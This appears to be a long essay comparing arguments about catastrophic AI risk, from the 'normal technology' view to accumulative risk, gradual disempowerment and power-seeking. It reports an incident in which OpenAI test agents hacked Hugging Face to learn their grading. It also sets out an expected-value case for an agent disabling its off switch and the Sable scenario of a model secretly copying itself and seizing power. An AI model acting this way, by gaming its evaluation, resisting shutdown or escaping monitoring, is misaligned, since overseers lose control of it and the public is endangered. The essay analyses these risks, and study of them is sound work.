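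In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model.

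The second admission weakens the original argument more than the first. No customer had yet adopted these agents, so the slow stages of application and diffusion could not have protected Hugging Face, and no buyer had had a chance to reject a badly controlled product.

Kapoor and Narayanan still defend most of their view. They say known methods would have prevented the breach, although controlling more capable agents will take further research. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They also point out that people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm. This is evidence that people can get a warning before a disaster, but it supports their optimism only if people also catch later agents early and companies act on what they learn.

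### The social media exception

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media did not follow the pattern. Its companies, whose feeds also run on a kind of AI, arguably gave safety too little weight. Competition made this worse, because TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Regulators were slow to respond.

They give two explanations. The first is that when a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually trace the failure and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, while the harms of social media are very hard to attribute. The second is that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's job.

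The history of social media supports the first explanation. A company has little commercial reason to fix a harm that nobody can prove it caused. Facebook opened in 2004, and in 2026 its owner was still disputing before a jury what had caused one young woman's illness. Researchers have not settled the average effect of social media on teenagers.

This exception matters because AI resembles social media more than it resembles cars. Companies such as Meta and Google provide both online and can release a new version to huge numbers of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is broad enough for some uses to resemble transport and others social media. Which one a use resembles depends on whether the victim can trace the harm and whether the cost falls on a company that could have prevented it.

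Programming agents look more like transport. The Indian Express opinion column *AI's real danger is not the future* describes how Anthropic's Claude Code damaged a project in Bengaluru that makes digital records of historic inscriptions. While clearing temporary files, the agent wrote a command with a misplaced quotation mark that began deleting the project's records. It took four minutes to identify its own command as the cause, and its safety system then twice blocked its attempts to stop the deletion. The project lost about 15% of its records.

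The project's leader could identify exactly what had gone wrong, which no parent can do when a teenager becomes depressed. Yet his organisation had to pay the 1.5 million rupees for better backups itself. Tracing a harm to its cause puts pressure on a company only if customers leave or a court makes it pay.

Companion chatbots look more like social media. If a lonely man becomes deluded after months of talking to one, he may have been ill already, and his illness may be why he talked to it so much. Researchers face the same problem when they study teenagers' use of Instagram. Chatbot conversations leave transcripts, which should make individual cases easier to investigate, but transcripts alone can't show how many users would have become ill without the chatbot.

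Fraud fits neither comparison. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model has no information about whether the person requesting a persuasive email is a marketer or a thief. The victim of a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, if any did, and the developer loses no customers over it. People may use the same general-purpose model to write software, relieve loneliness and draft scams. Its developer has a strong commercial reason to fix software errors, because paying customers will notice them, and weaker reasons to fix problems with the other uses.

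### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also place AI in a long line of earlier inventions, but they compare it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy instead of machines. These institutions let millions of strangers coordinate by reducing a complicated world to simple summaries, such as prices and census categories. A large language model summarises an enormous body of human writing in a form that people can question in ordinary language.

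Every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to leave out helps some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical.

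Farrell and Shalizi use this comparison to question predictions that AI will make governments carry out a leader's orders perfectly. Officials constantly have to weigh goals that have no common measure. An American agency that created public jobs in the 1930s had to choose between stimulating the economy and immediately helping the unemployed, and an algorithm can't make that choice until somebody decides how much each goal counts. Chinese leaders judge local officials by economic statistics, and the officials already manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect this contest between leaders and officials to continue if the leaders start relying on reports from language models, though it is uncertain which side will gain.

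Farrell and Shalizi build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which rejected treating such models as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making. That is a useful correction to science fiction, but developers now build agents that pursue a goal over many steps, and Hugging Face needed protection from OpenAI's agents whether or not those agents had motives of their own.

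The comparison with institutions also gives reason for concern. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvest, so the central authorities took crops that people needed to eat, and more than 30 million starved. The statistics had no aims or intelligence. If AI is a social technology like a bureaucracy, it could still contribute to a disaster on that scale.

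### Whether people will hand over power

O'Neil rejects the extinction scenarios because she expects people to refuse to give power to AI agents they distrust. She cites the protests against AI data centres as evidence of that distrust. She adds that agents have no bodies to attack anyone with, and that the authorities can prosecute people who direct them to steal.

O'Neil's best point is that the faults that make agents dangerous also give people reason not to trust them with power. But developers are trying to remove those faults, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor, organisations give more important work to systems that have proved reliable. O'Neil's reason for expecting restraint would therefore weaken as agents improved, and would disappear if they became dependable enough to earn people's trust.

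People also use tools they don't fully trust. The Bengaluru project let an agent run commands that could delete its archive, and there is a danger even if only some organisations take the same risk with something more important. The protests are weak evidence of restraint, since O'Neil herself says that people also object to dirty air, higher energy prices and lost jobs. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them control. O'Neil expects some of the criminal gangs to operate from North Korea and Russia, where they would be hard to prosecute because Western police can rarely arrest anyone there.

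Her argument still counts against scenarios in which whole societies give AI control of everything without noticing its faults, but it does less to rule out a disaster that begins with one reckless government or company, or with a break-in.

### Past panics about technology

People have often raised the alarm about new technologies, and some see that history as a reason to discount the alarm about AI. The psychologist Amy Orben described this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Later generations had similar worries about television, video games and smartphones.

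Orben describes a cycle in which the public becomes anxious about a new technology, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the last technology. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then the public has begun to worry about a newer technology.

This history shows that widespread alarm is weak evidence of serious harm, but not that any particular alarm is false. Orben's examples mostly concern what media do to young people, whereas the gravest fears about AI involve weapons, infrastructure and control. Warnings about some other technologies, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, were right, and both harmed a great many people after their manufacturers dismissed early evidence of the danger.

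The record of past technologies is even less helpful for judging the risk of extinction. People can only look back on technologies that didn't kill everybody, however dangerous those technologies were. Orben's account of slow research is also a reason to worry, because if scientists usually deliver their answers after a technology has spread, policymakers will respond late to real dangers as well as imaginary ones.

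### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies talk about extinction to draw regulators' attention away from harms that AI already does. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), lists such harms, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography and wage theft through management software. One of their examples of extinction talk is a statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, signed by hundreds of industry leaders in 2023, that likened the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

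Other writers have since made similar arguments. In response to the Hugging Face breach, Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argues that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is milder. It accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but gives priority to more urgent harms because researchers have limited resources.

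In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

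This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only one AI risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments, which are Bender and Hanna's main concern. Legislatures have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets, so one subject can displace another even if everyone still cares about both. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, not the effect of years of lobbying.

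The danger of extinction can be real even if talking about it distracts from other harms. Bender and Hanna also have a more direct reason to dismiss it, which is that they think language models can't understand or reason. They compare the models to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. That comparison is much less convincing now that OpenAI's agents, whatever they understood, have broken into another company's systems.

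Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument for putting familiar harms first. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, people and organisations will use it to advance their own interests, and it will amplify existing problems such as discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but are extremely serious and, if their view of AI is right, far more important than the catastrophic risks.

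## The case that familiar harms will grow and combine

Other researchers are more pessimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about much the same harms. They think the harms could make one another worse, or could slowly remove institutions' reasons to look after people, until nobody could repair the damage.

### Incentives carried over from social media

In MIT Technology Review, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that five features of social media have harmed society and could reappear in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Companies had a commercial reason for each.

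Early internet users expected websites to be free and had no easy way to make small payments, so companies sold users' attention to advertisers. A company that earns money this way wants people to stay as long as possible, whether or not it does them any good. Chatbot makers face the same temptation, and Schneier and Sanders think adverts inside a conversation could do more damage than adverts beside search results. Someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a toaster can't tell whether it names a brand because the toaster is good or because the manufacturer paid.

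Advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy, so platforms surveil their users and collect as much personal information as they can. Schneier and Sanders cite a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracking each Facebook user's activity on the web. An AI assistant that handled someone's mail, calendar and shopping would need to know even more about them, and they might trust it like a friend.

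Posts spread fastest when they provoke people, so a platform that wants clicks has a reason to promote outrage. AI makes provocative posts cheaper to produce. Researchers at Indiana University found a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that someone appeared to be running with ChatGPT.

Companies also gain when customers find it hard to leave, because they can treat those customers worse without losing them. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. They might stay with an AI assistant because it has learned their habits or because they have grown fond of it. This lock-in helps a few large firms stay dominant, and Schneier and Sanders say these firms use their wealth to block laws that would limit their power.

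The parallel is weaker for lock-in than for surveillance. Changing chatbots doesn't cut a student off from her classmates the way leaving Instagram does, so the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on social media should matter less. Many AI companies also charge subscriptions, which reduces their need for advertising but doesn't stop them from collecting data.

Schneier and Sanders think people can still prevent these harms through competition law, rules that let customers take their data elsewhere, and publicly owned AI. They think the stakes are higher than with social media because AI will also influence how people write laws, design products and diagnose diseases. Their argument supports expecting much more harm, but it doesn't by itself show that AI would cause a catastrophe.

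In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, called social media humanity's first contact with AI, because AI chose what people saw. They called systems such as chatbots the second contact, because AI now creates the material. They warned that companies that had competed for people's attention would start to compete for intimacy. In an essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that year, they wrote that humanity had lost the first encounter.

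Social media feeds used AI to pursue a simple goal, engagement, before anyone understood the side effects. But the claim that humanity lost to them goes beyond the evidence about social media's effects on mood and politics. The experience of social media is a reason to worry about the incentives behind chatbots, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much damage they will do.

### How one harm could worsen another

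A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) breaks the idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose false information alone would do 10 units of harm and cyberattacks alone would do 20. Together they would do 30 if they didn't interact, but under the second claim they would do far more.

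His main reason is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others, and he describes four ways this could happen:

- Inequality and unemployment could leave many people resentful and willing to support those who want to overthrow the existing elite, and the resulting conflict would weaken the government.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 left Britain's hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
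- Rich people could insulate themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to fix the problems would feel the least pressure to do it.
- False information could leave people unable to agree on what was wrong.

Bales then suggests three routes from a weakened society to a permanent disaster. A few governments or companies could gain enough power to keep it indefinitely. Competition could push people to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue crude targets, such as economic growth without regard to pollution. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if people had already given them much of it and could no longer organise a response.

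Evidence supports some of the steps. Researchers have linked inequality to political instability, and the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, and Bales calls the final step speculative. He also acknowledges that one harm can reduce others, for instance if a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation.

Bales deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly. He compares this to NASA looking for ways a space mission could fail, without claiming that any of them will happen. This is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but it can't show that catastrophe is likely, because it leaves out cases where AI helps defenders more than attackers.

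### Collapse without a takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a system far more capable than people takes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which individual greenhouse gas emissions seem minor but together can alter the climate irreversibly.

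The final shock could be fairly modest. A society with reliable institutions and spare capacity might survive a cyberattack that would ruin one already struggling with unemployment, distrust and failing infrastructure. Those existing problems would be most of the cause of the collapse.

If Kasirzadeh is right, preventing fraud or protecting privacy would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, so Bender and Hanna's choice between present harms and the end of humanity is partly a false one. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system.

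Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply shows that a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, and the connections that spread a crisis can also carry food, vaccines and expertise to places that need them.

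She also answers the complaint that her model is too complicated to predict anything. She says the complexity is realistic and that researchers could look for early warning signs. But she admits it's still unclear how to identify these signs, so a government could not yet use her theory to tell whether its country was close to a dangerous threshold.

### One chain, link by link

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040, where years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment have left societies fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The table follows this chain from something AI can already do to an irreversible outcome. It labels each step "observed" if it has happened, "plausible" if something similar has happened or the mechanism is well understood, and "conjectural" if there is no close precedent.

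| Link | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into computer systems | Observed | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 |
| Attackers use AI to cause a regional blackout | Plausible | Hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015, without such AI |
| Attacks black out three continents at once | Conjectural | No cyberattack has come close, and grids differ in their equipment and operators |
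| The blackouts crash the world economy | Plausible | Payments, factories and hospitals depend on electricity, although most past blackouts were too short and local to do this |
| The crash causes mass unrest, and false information hampers the response | Plausible | Economic crises have led to unrest before, although experiments on social media have found little effect on polarisation |
| Regional conflicts grow into large wars | Conjectural | Governments in crisis might fight, but they might also be too weak or too busy at home |
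| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Conjectural | No global collapse of this kind has happened, and societies recovered from both world wars |

A chain is only as likely as all its links together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the last four links has a 20% chance of following from the one before. The chance that all four follow is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

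Now suppose that years of other AI harms have doubled each chance to 40%:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0256, or 2.56%.

The whole chain is now 16 times as likely, although no single link has become more than twice as likely. This is the best reason to take Bales and Kasirzadeh seriously even if each harm looks manageable. But by the same arithmetic, if better institutions halved each of the original chances to 10%, the chain would become one sixteenth as likely as it was at first. Many other chains could also lead to a collapse, so the probability of this one would be only part of the total risk.

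### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control of their future without a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments broadly serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't safely neglect everyone. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

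If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, people would have less influence as both workers and consumers. Workers could not threaten to strike if their employer no longer needed them, and people without wages would have little to spend, so companies would gain less from making what those people wanted. AI could also become better than people at doing whatever already makes money, including selling products that harm their users. Rich companies could then use their money to obtain favourable laws, which would make them richer still. Eventually people might have too little influence to secure even food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system ever attacks anyone.

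*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic path to harm in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Earlier machines replaced some human skills but left people with others to sell. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it might eventually compete with people at almost every kind of work, including any new jobs it creates. Their argument depends heavily on this prediction, because people will keep much of their bargaining power if employers still need them for a large share of important work.

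Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources instead of taxing their people's work. Rulers who don't need taxpayers have less reason to listen to them. The example is useful but imperfect, because Norway has remained democratic with its oil wealth, and Kuwait and Qatar spend heavily on their citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and all three states still need people to staff their offices and armies, while a government with capable enough AI might not.

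A reader on the online forum LessWrong asked for *Gradual Disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, such as the example of the rentier states. The argument about culture is harder to test, but a critic's rough notes published online, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, call it a great point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI did the work, a culture could become much worse for people and still prosper.

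### Whether politics could protect people

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people who lose their economic power will still have the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It concludes that the remedies for disempowerment will therefore be political. For instance, a government could tax the companies that own the AI and share out the money.

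Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one source of influence would survive the loss of the others. Rulers have often had to give way because officials or soldiers refused to obey. If AI did those jobs, a ruler could ignore an election with less fear of refusal, and an automated security force could put down a revolt. But this could happen only after people had let AI take over the police and army, so keeping people in those jobs is an obvious precaution.

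*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when people would remain better off than some baseline as AI became more capable. It considers the objection that institutions would protect people whatever the AI's values, but argues that institutions only shift the problem to whoever enforces the rules. If AI enforces them, people depend on how much that AI cares about them or, if a small group controls the AI, on how much that group cares about everyone else.

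That reply applies to every government, since citizens have always depended on people with the power to enforce the law. Constitutions handle the problem by dividing that power, and they could divide control of AI in the same way. The difference is that a court or parliament today can rely on the many people whose cooperation the government needs.

But in the version of the model used for its calculations, people can stay above the baseline even if the AI only partly cares about them, provided human productivity rises as fast as AI's capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing valuable work by directing and checking AI, so their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about whether human work will keep its value, which only economic data gathered over time can settle.

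### Whether societies correct course

Gradual harm leaves time to respond, while a sudden loss of control might not. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies develop defenses against new technologies. People learned to filter spam, and they are slowly learning to deal with social media. But the social media settlements of 2026 came more than two decades after Facebook opened. If AI changes much faster than social media did, a response that slow may come too late.

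People may also fail to notice that they are losing influence, because average incomes could rise at the same time and the usual economic figures would look healthy. Bales adds that those who recognised the problem might be unable to act alone, since a company that refused to use AI could lose customers to competitors that used it. Governments have often dealt with similar pressure over pollution by setting the same rules for every company, but this is much harder when the competitors are countries.

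Covid-19 was a partial test of how societies handle combined crises. Illness, unemployment, disrupted trade and false information struck at the same time in most of the world. Governments made serious mistakes and millions of people died, but scientists produced vaccines within a year and most institutions survived. This is evidence that modern societies are not close to collapse, though AI could cause crises more often, leaving less time to recover between them.

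### Whether the same reasoning would have condemned the internet

Someone writing in 2000 could have applied Bales's first two claims to the internet and predicted that it would bring fraud, surveillance, false information and new monopolies, and that some of these would make others worse. Much of that came true. Thieves use stolen personal data to make frauds more convincing, and Facebook's dominance in Myanmar gave the military's propaganda a wide audience.

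The third claim would have been wrong about the internet, at least so far, because the internet has not caused a global collapse. A list of interacting harms is therefore poor evidence that catastrophe will follow. Bales claims only that such a list is a reason to investigate. One technology over three decades is also a small sample, and people could have been lucky. Still, anyone who makes a stronger claim than Bales has to explain what would make AI different.

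Kulveit and colleagues' argument would not have predicted disaster from the internet, because the internet did not end institutions' dependence on people. It changed what people did for a living, but companies still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. The internet's history is therefore weak evidence for or against their argument.

### What the scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating people too much like spectators. He argues that their scenarios include feedback that worsens harms but omit feedback that slows them. When people believe a technology threatens them, they organise, strike, protest and vote, and this changes how the technology develops. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and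 demanded rules on the use of AI.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government keeps tight control over companies and public debate. A permanent, worldwide loss of human influence would have to happen despite all these differences. He thinks a strong public reaction could redirect AI's development before the most advanced systems exist, and he calls such a turning point a "social singularity".

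This is a good criticism of claims that people will drift quietly into powerlessness. It is less fair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes riots and whose account of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička's examples also give mixed support for optimism. By his own account, the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the Luddites did not stop the spread of machines. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that workers have usually won concessions by withholding labour that somebody needed, as the Hollywood writers did.

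Resistance could make matters worse. Jedlička warns that conflict over AI might turn violent within or between countries, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the people in power for decades. He also concedes that societies may not keep correcting their mistakes as they have in the past, because none has yet had to deal with AI more capable than its people.

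## The case that AI is a danger of a new kind

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control because institutions no longer need them, without any AI system resisting its owners. People who hold the third view do expect AI to resist, and think a system more capable than humans could pursue an aim nobody intended, prevent anyone from correcting it, and leave humanity extinct or permanently powerless.

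Bostrom illustrated the idea with a deliberately absurd example in which a stationery company tells a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. O'Connell (2026) recalls in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that a small but vocal group held such fears about a decade ago. He didn't share them, but writes that the group and its ideas are no longer fringe at all.

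### The argument in four premises

Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the central argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. They ask whether AI systems might seek power, whether they might obtain it, and whether that could lead to catastrophe. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will match or exceed people at most consequential tasks.
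2. Developers cannot yet reliably set the aims of such systems.
3. Many different aims would give a system a reason to gain resources and to prevent people from stopping it.
4. Systems with such aims and abilities could prevail over people.

If all four are true, a company could cause a catastrophe by building such a system with no harmful intention at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case that AI is a new kind of danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They feared a future superintelligence that would exceed every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) stresses that the two were not worried about any system that existed when they wrote.

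### Abilities beyond the human level

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because a larger head needs a wider birth canal, which makes walking harder, but a company can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best.

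Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself as fast as its hardware allows. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars suggests that AI learns much more slowly where practice is dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that self-driving cars took two decades because today's AI needs far more examples than people do, noting that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The forecasters see no reason why future AI should need far more examples than people. One reader who agreed with their overall case objected that learner drivers may be relying on skills that evolution built into their brains.

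The first premise is plausible because AI already outperforms people at a growing number of tasks. It remains unproven for all the work that gives people power, including running organisations and winning political support.

### Setting a system's aims

Developers build a modern AI system by choosing a training method that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well at its training tasks, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has compared designing the training method to designing the principle of evolution. Nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will aim at in an unfamiliar situation.

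MIRI divides the difficulty into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal, which Bostrom's stationery company failed to do. Inner alignment means getting a system to adopt the chosen goal at all, which MIRI considers the more fundamental problem. Its researchers point out that natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, yet people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, a taste that once led them to nourishing meals and now leads them to junk food.

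But evolution may be a misleading guide. Kraus points out that no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make changes, and nobody had to sell the result while complying with the law. MIRI's researchers answer that tests measure only behaviour, and a capable system could behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. Training that penalises visibly dangerous reasoning could also teach a system to hide that reasoning.

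Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI could help researchers solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any AI that could find a solution on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus doubts this, because a system might be safe enough to work with and still produce useful ideas.

The second premise has good support if it means only that nobody can verify an AI system's aims. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who studied how AI models work internally said publicly that the field was far from understanding them. But Yudkowsky and Soares need a stronger claim, that current methods will almost certainly produce aims incompatible with human survival. That claim remains unproven, because an aim nobody can verify might still be harmless.

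### Resources and the off switch

The third premise does not require an AI system to fear death. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance its operator will switch it off first.

- Switch left alone: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 expected score
- Switch disabled: 0.9 expected score

If the agent chooses the action with the higher expected score, it will disable its off switch, whether its task is making paperclips or curing a disease. Getting money or computing power could raise the score in a similar way. MIRI's researchers add that a change of goal is also an obstacle, because the agent would stop working towards the old one.

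If the developer penalized the agent more than 0.18 for disabling the switch, the agent would leave it alone. But the agent might still stay on by persuading the operator not to use the switch, or by running a copy of itself elsewhere, so the developer would have to anticipate those methods too. The third premise depends heavily on the second, because developers who could reliably set a system's aims could make accepting shutdown one of them.

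Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss mathematical work showing that, in some models of decision-making, the best strategy tends to gain power or keep options open. They warn that this does not show that trained systems will follow that strategy. Many aims also require few resources. For example, an agent that must book one train ticket by noon gains little from controlling a power station. The premise that AI systems will seek power is most convincing for systems that pursue open-ended aims over long periods, and companies have a commercial reason to build them.

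### Whether AI could prevail

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. They think the superintelligence would discover strategies and technologies that people could not anticipate. It could also think much faster than people and copy itself within minutes.

They illustrate this with a story about an AI system called Sable. Sable secretly steals the numbers that make up its own model and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic, then improves itself into a full superintelligence and builds microscopic factories that can copy themselves.

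Kraus also points out that people have a chance to stop Sable at each stage of the story. Better security could prevent the theft or keep the system out of laboratories, and cheap AI models could continuously check its messages for signs of a plot. Even a superintelligence might need slow experiments to invent new weapons. By then there might be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which could help people resist.

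Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with each other instead of with people. Kraus replies that people might not need perfect control of the agents to prevent this. The fourth premise is the least well supported, because nobody can observe a contest between people and a system that does not exist.

### Where its supporters differ

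Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other supporters of the argument are less certain.

MIRI quotes Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes an April 2024 statement in which he put the existential threat above 50%. Much of the gap between him and MIRI could come from modest disagreements about each premise. If all four premises must hold, a 90% chance of catastrophe requires each one to be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it, while a 10% chance requires only about 56%.

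The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a more conditional argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe how people might lose control of general-purpose agents with skills such as deception, persuasion and hacking. They propose instead a "Scientist AI" that would explain things without acting as an agent, and could speed up research and check other AI systems. This would avoid the third premise if a system could be extremely useful without pursuing its own goals. MIRI's researchers doubt that it could, because they think solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing goals.

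The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would start improving itself in a repeating loop within two to ten years. But its forecasters are more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about ordinary controls. In one version of their scenario, humanity survives because a mediocre control system gives people enough time to find better solutions.

### What the internet lacks

On this view, AI differs from the internet because it can have aims, make plans, improve itself and cause harms that people cannot reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki take the risk of catastrophe seriously but doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. They point out that automated planning, learning from feedback and self-copying software all have long histories.

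The cables that carry the internet's data have no aims, but social media feeds select posts to keep people engaged, so they optimise for a target much as an agent does. A feed has fewer ways to reach its target than an agent could have. It can change what millions of people see, but it can't write a new program or disable the company's controls. Stockfish, a chess program, always plays to win, but it endangers nobody because it can only move chess pieces. A system with an equally fixed aim and access to email, money and software tools could do far more damage.

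Planning is also older than today's AI. The chess program Stockfish plans its moves, and a computer virus can carry out a sequence of steps its author planned. But an AI agent can work out new steps as it runs, which may let it get around an obstacle its developer never considered. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that an agent's errors may also accumulate, so being allowed to act over a long period does not mean it will do so well.

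The WannaCry malware spread between computers without anyone directing each infection, but it could not improve itself. A security researcher slowed it by registering a web address that its code checked before spreading, and the existing copies could not rewrite themselves to remove the check. Today's AI models don't fully improve themselves either, since a chatbot can respond differently to new information during a conversation while its underlying model stays the same. The stronger reason to expect self-improvement is that developers increasingly use AI to build the next AI.

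Societies can still sue internet platforms and change how they work, even though some of the internet's harms can't be reversed. Nobody can bring back the people killed in Myanmar, and hospitals and banks now depend on the internet too heavily for anyone to switch it off safely. Soares argues in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) that people would get no second attempt with superintelligence. That would be a profound difference, but it isn't separate evidence for the argument, because people would lose the chance to respond only if AI could defeat their attempts to stop it, which is the fourth premise.

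AI agents also depend on the internet for much of their reach. An agent confined to one isolated computer has few ways to gain resources, whatever its aim. The new danger would come largely from combining a system that can plan with a world already connected by the internet.

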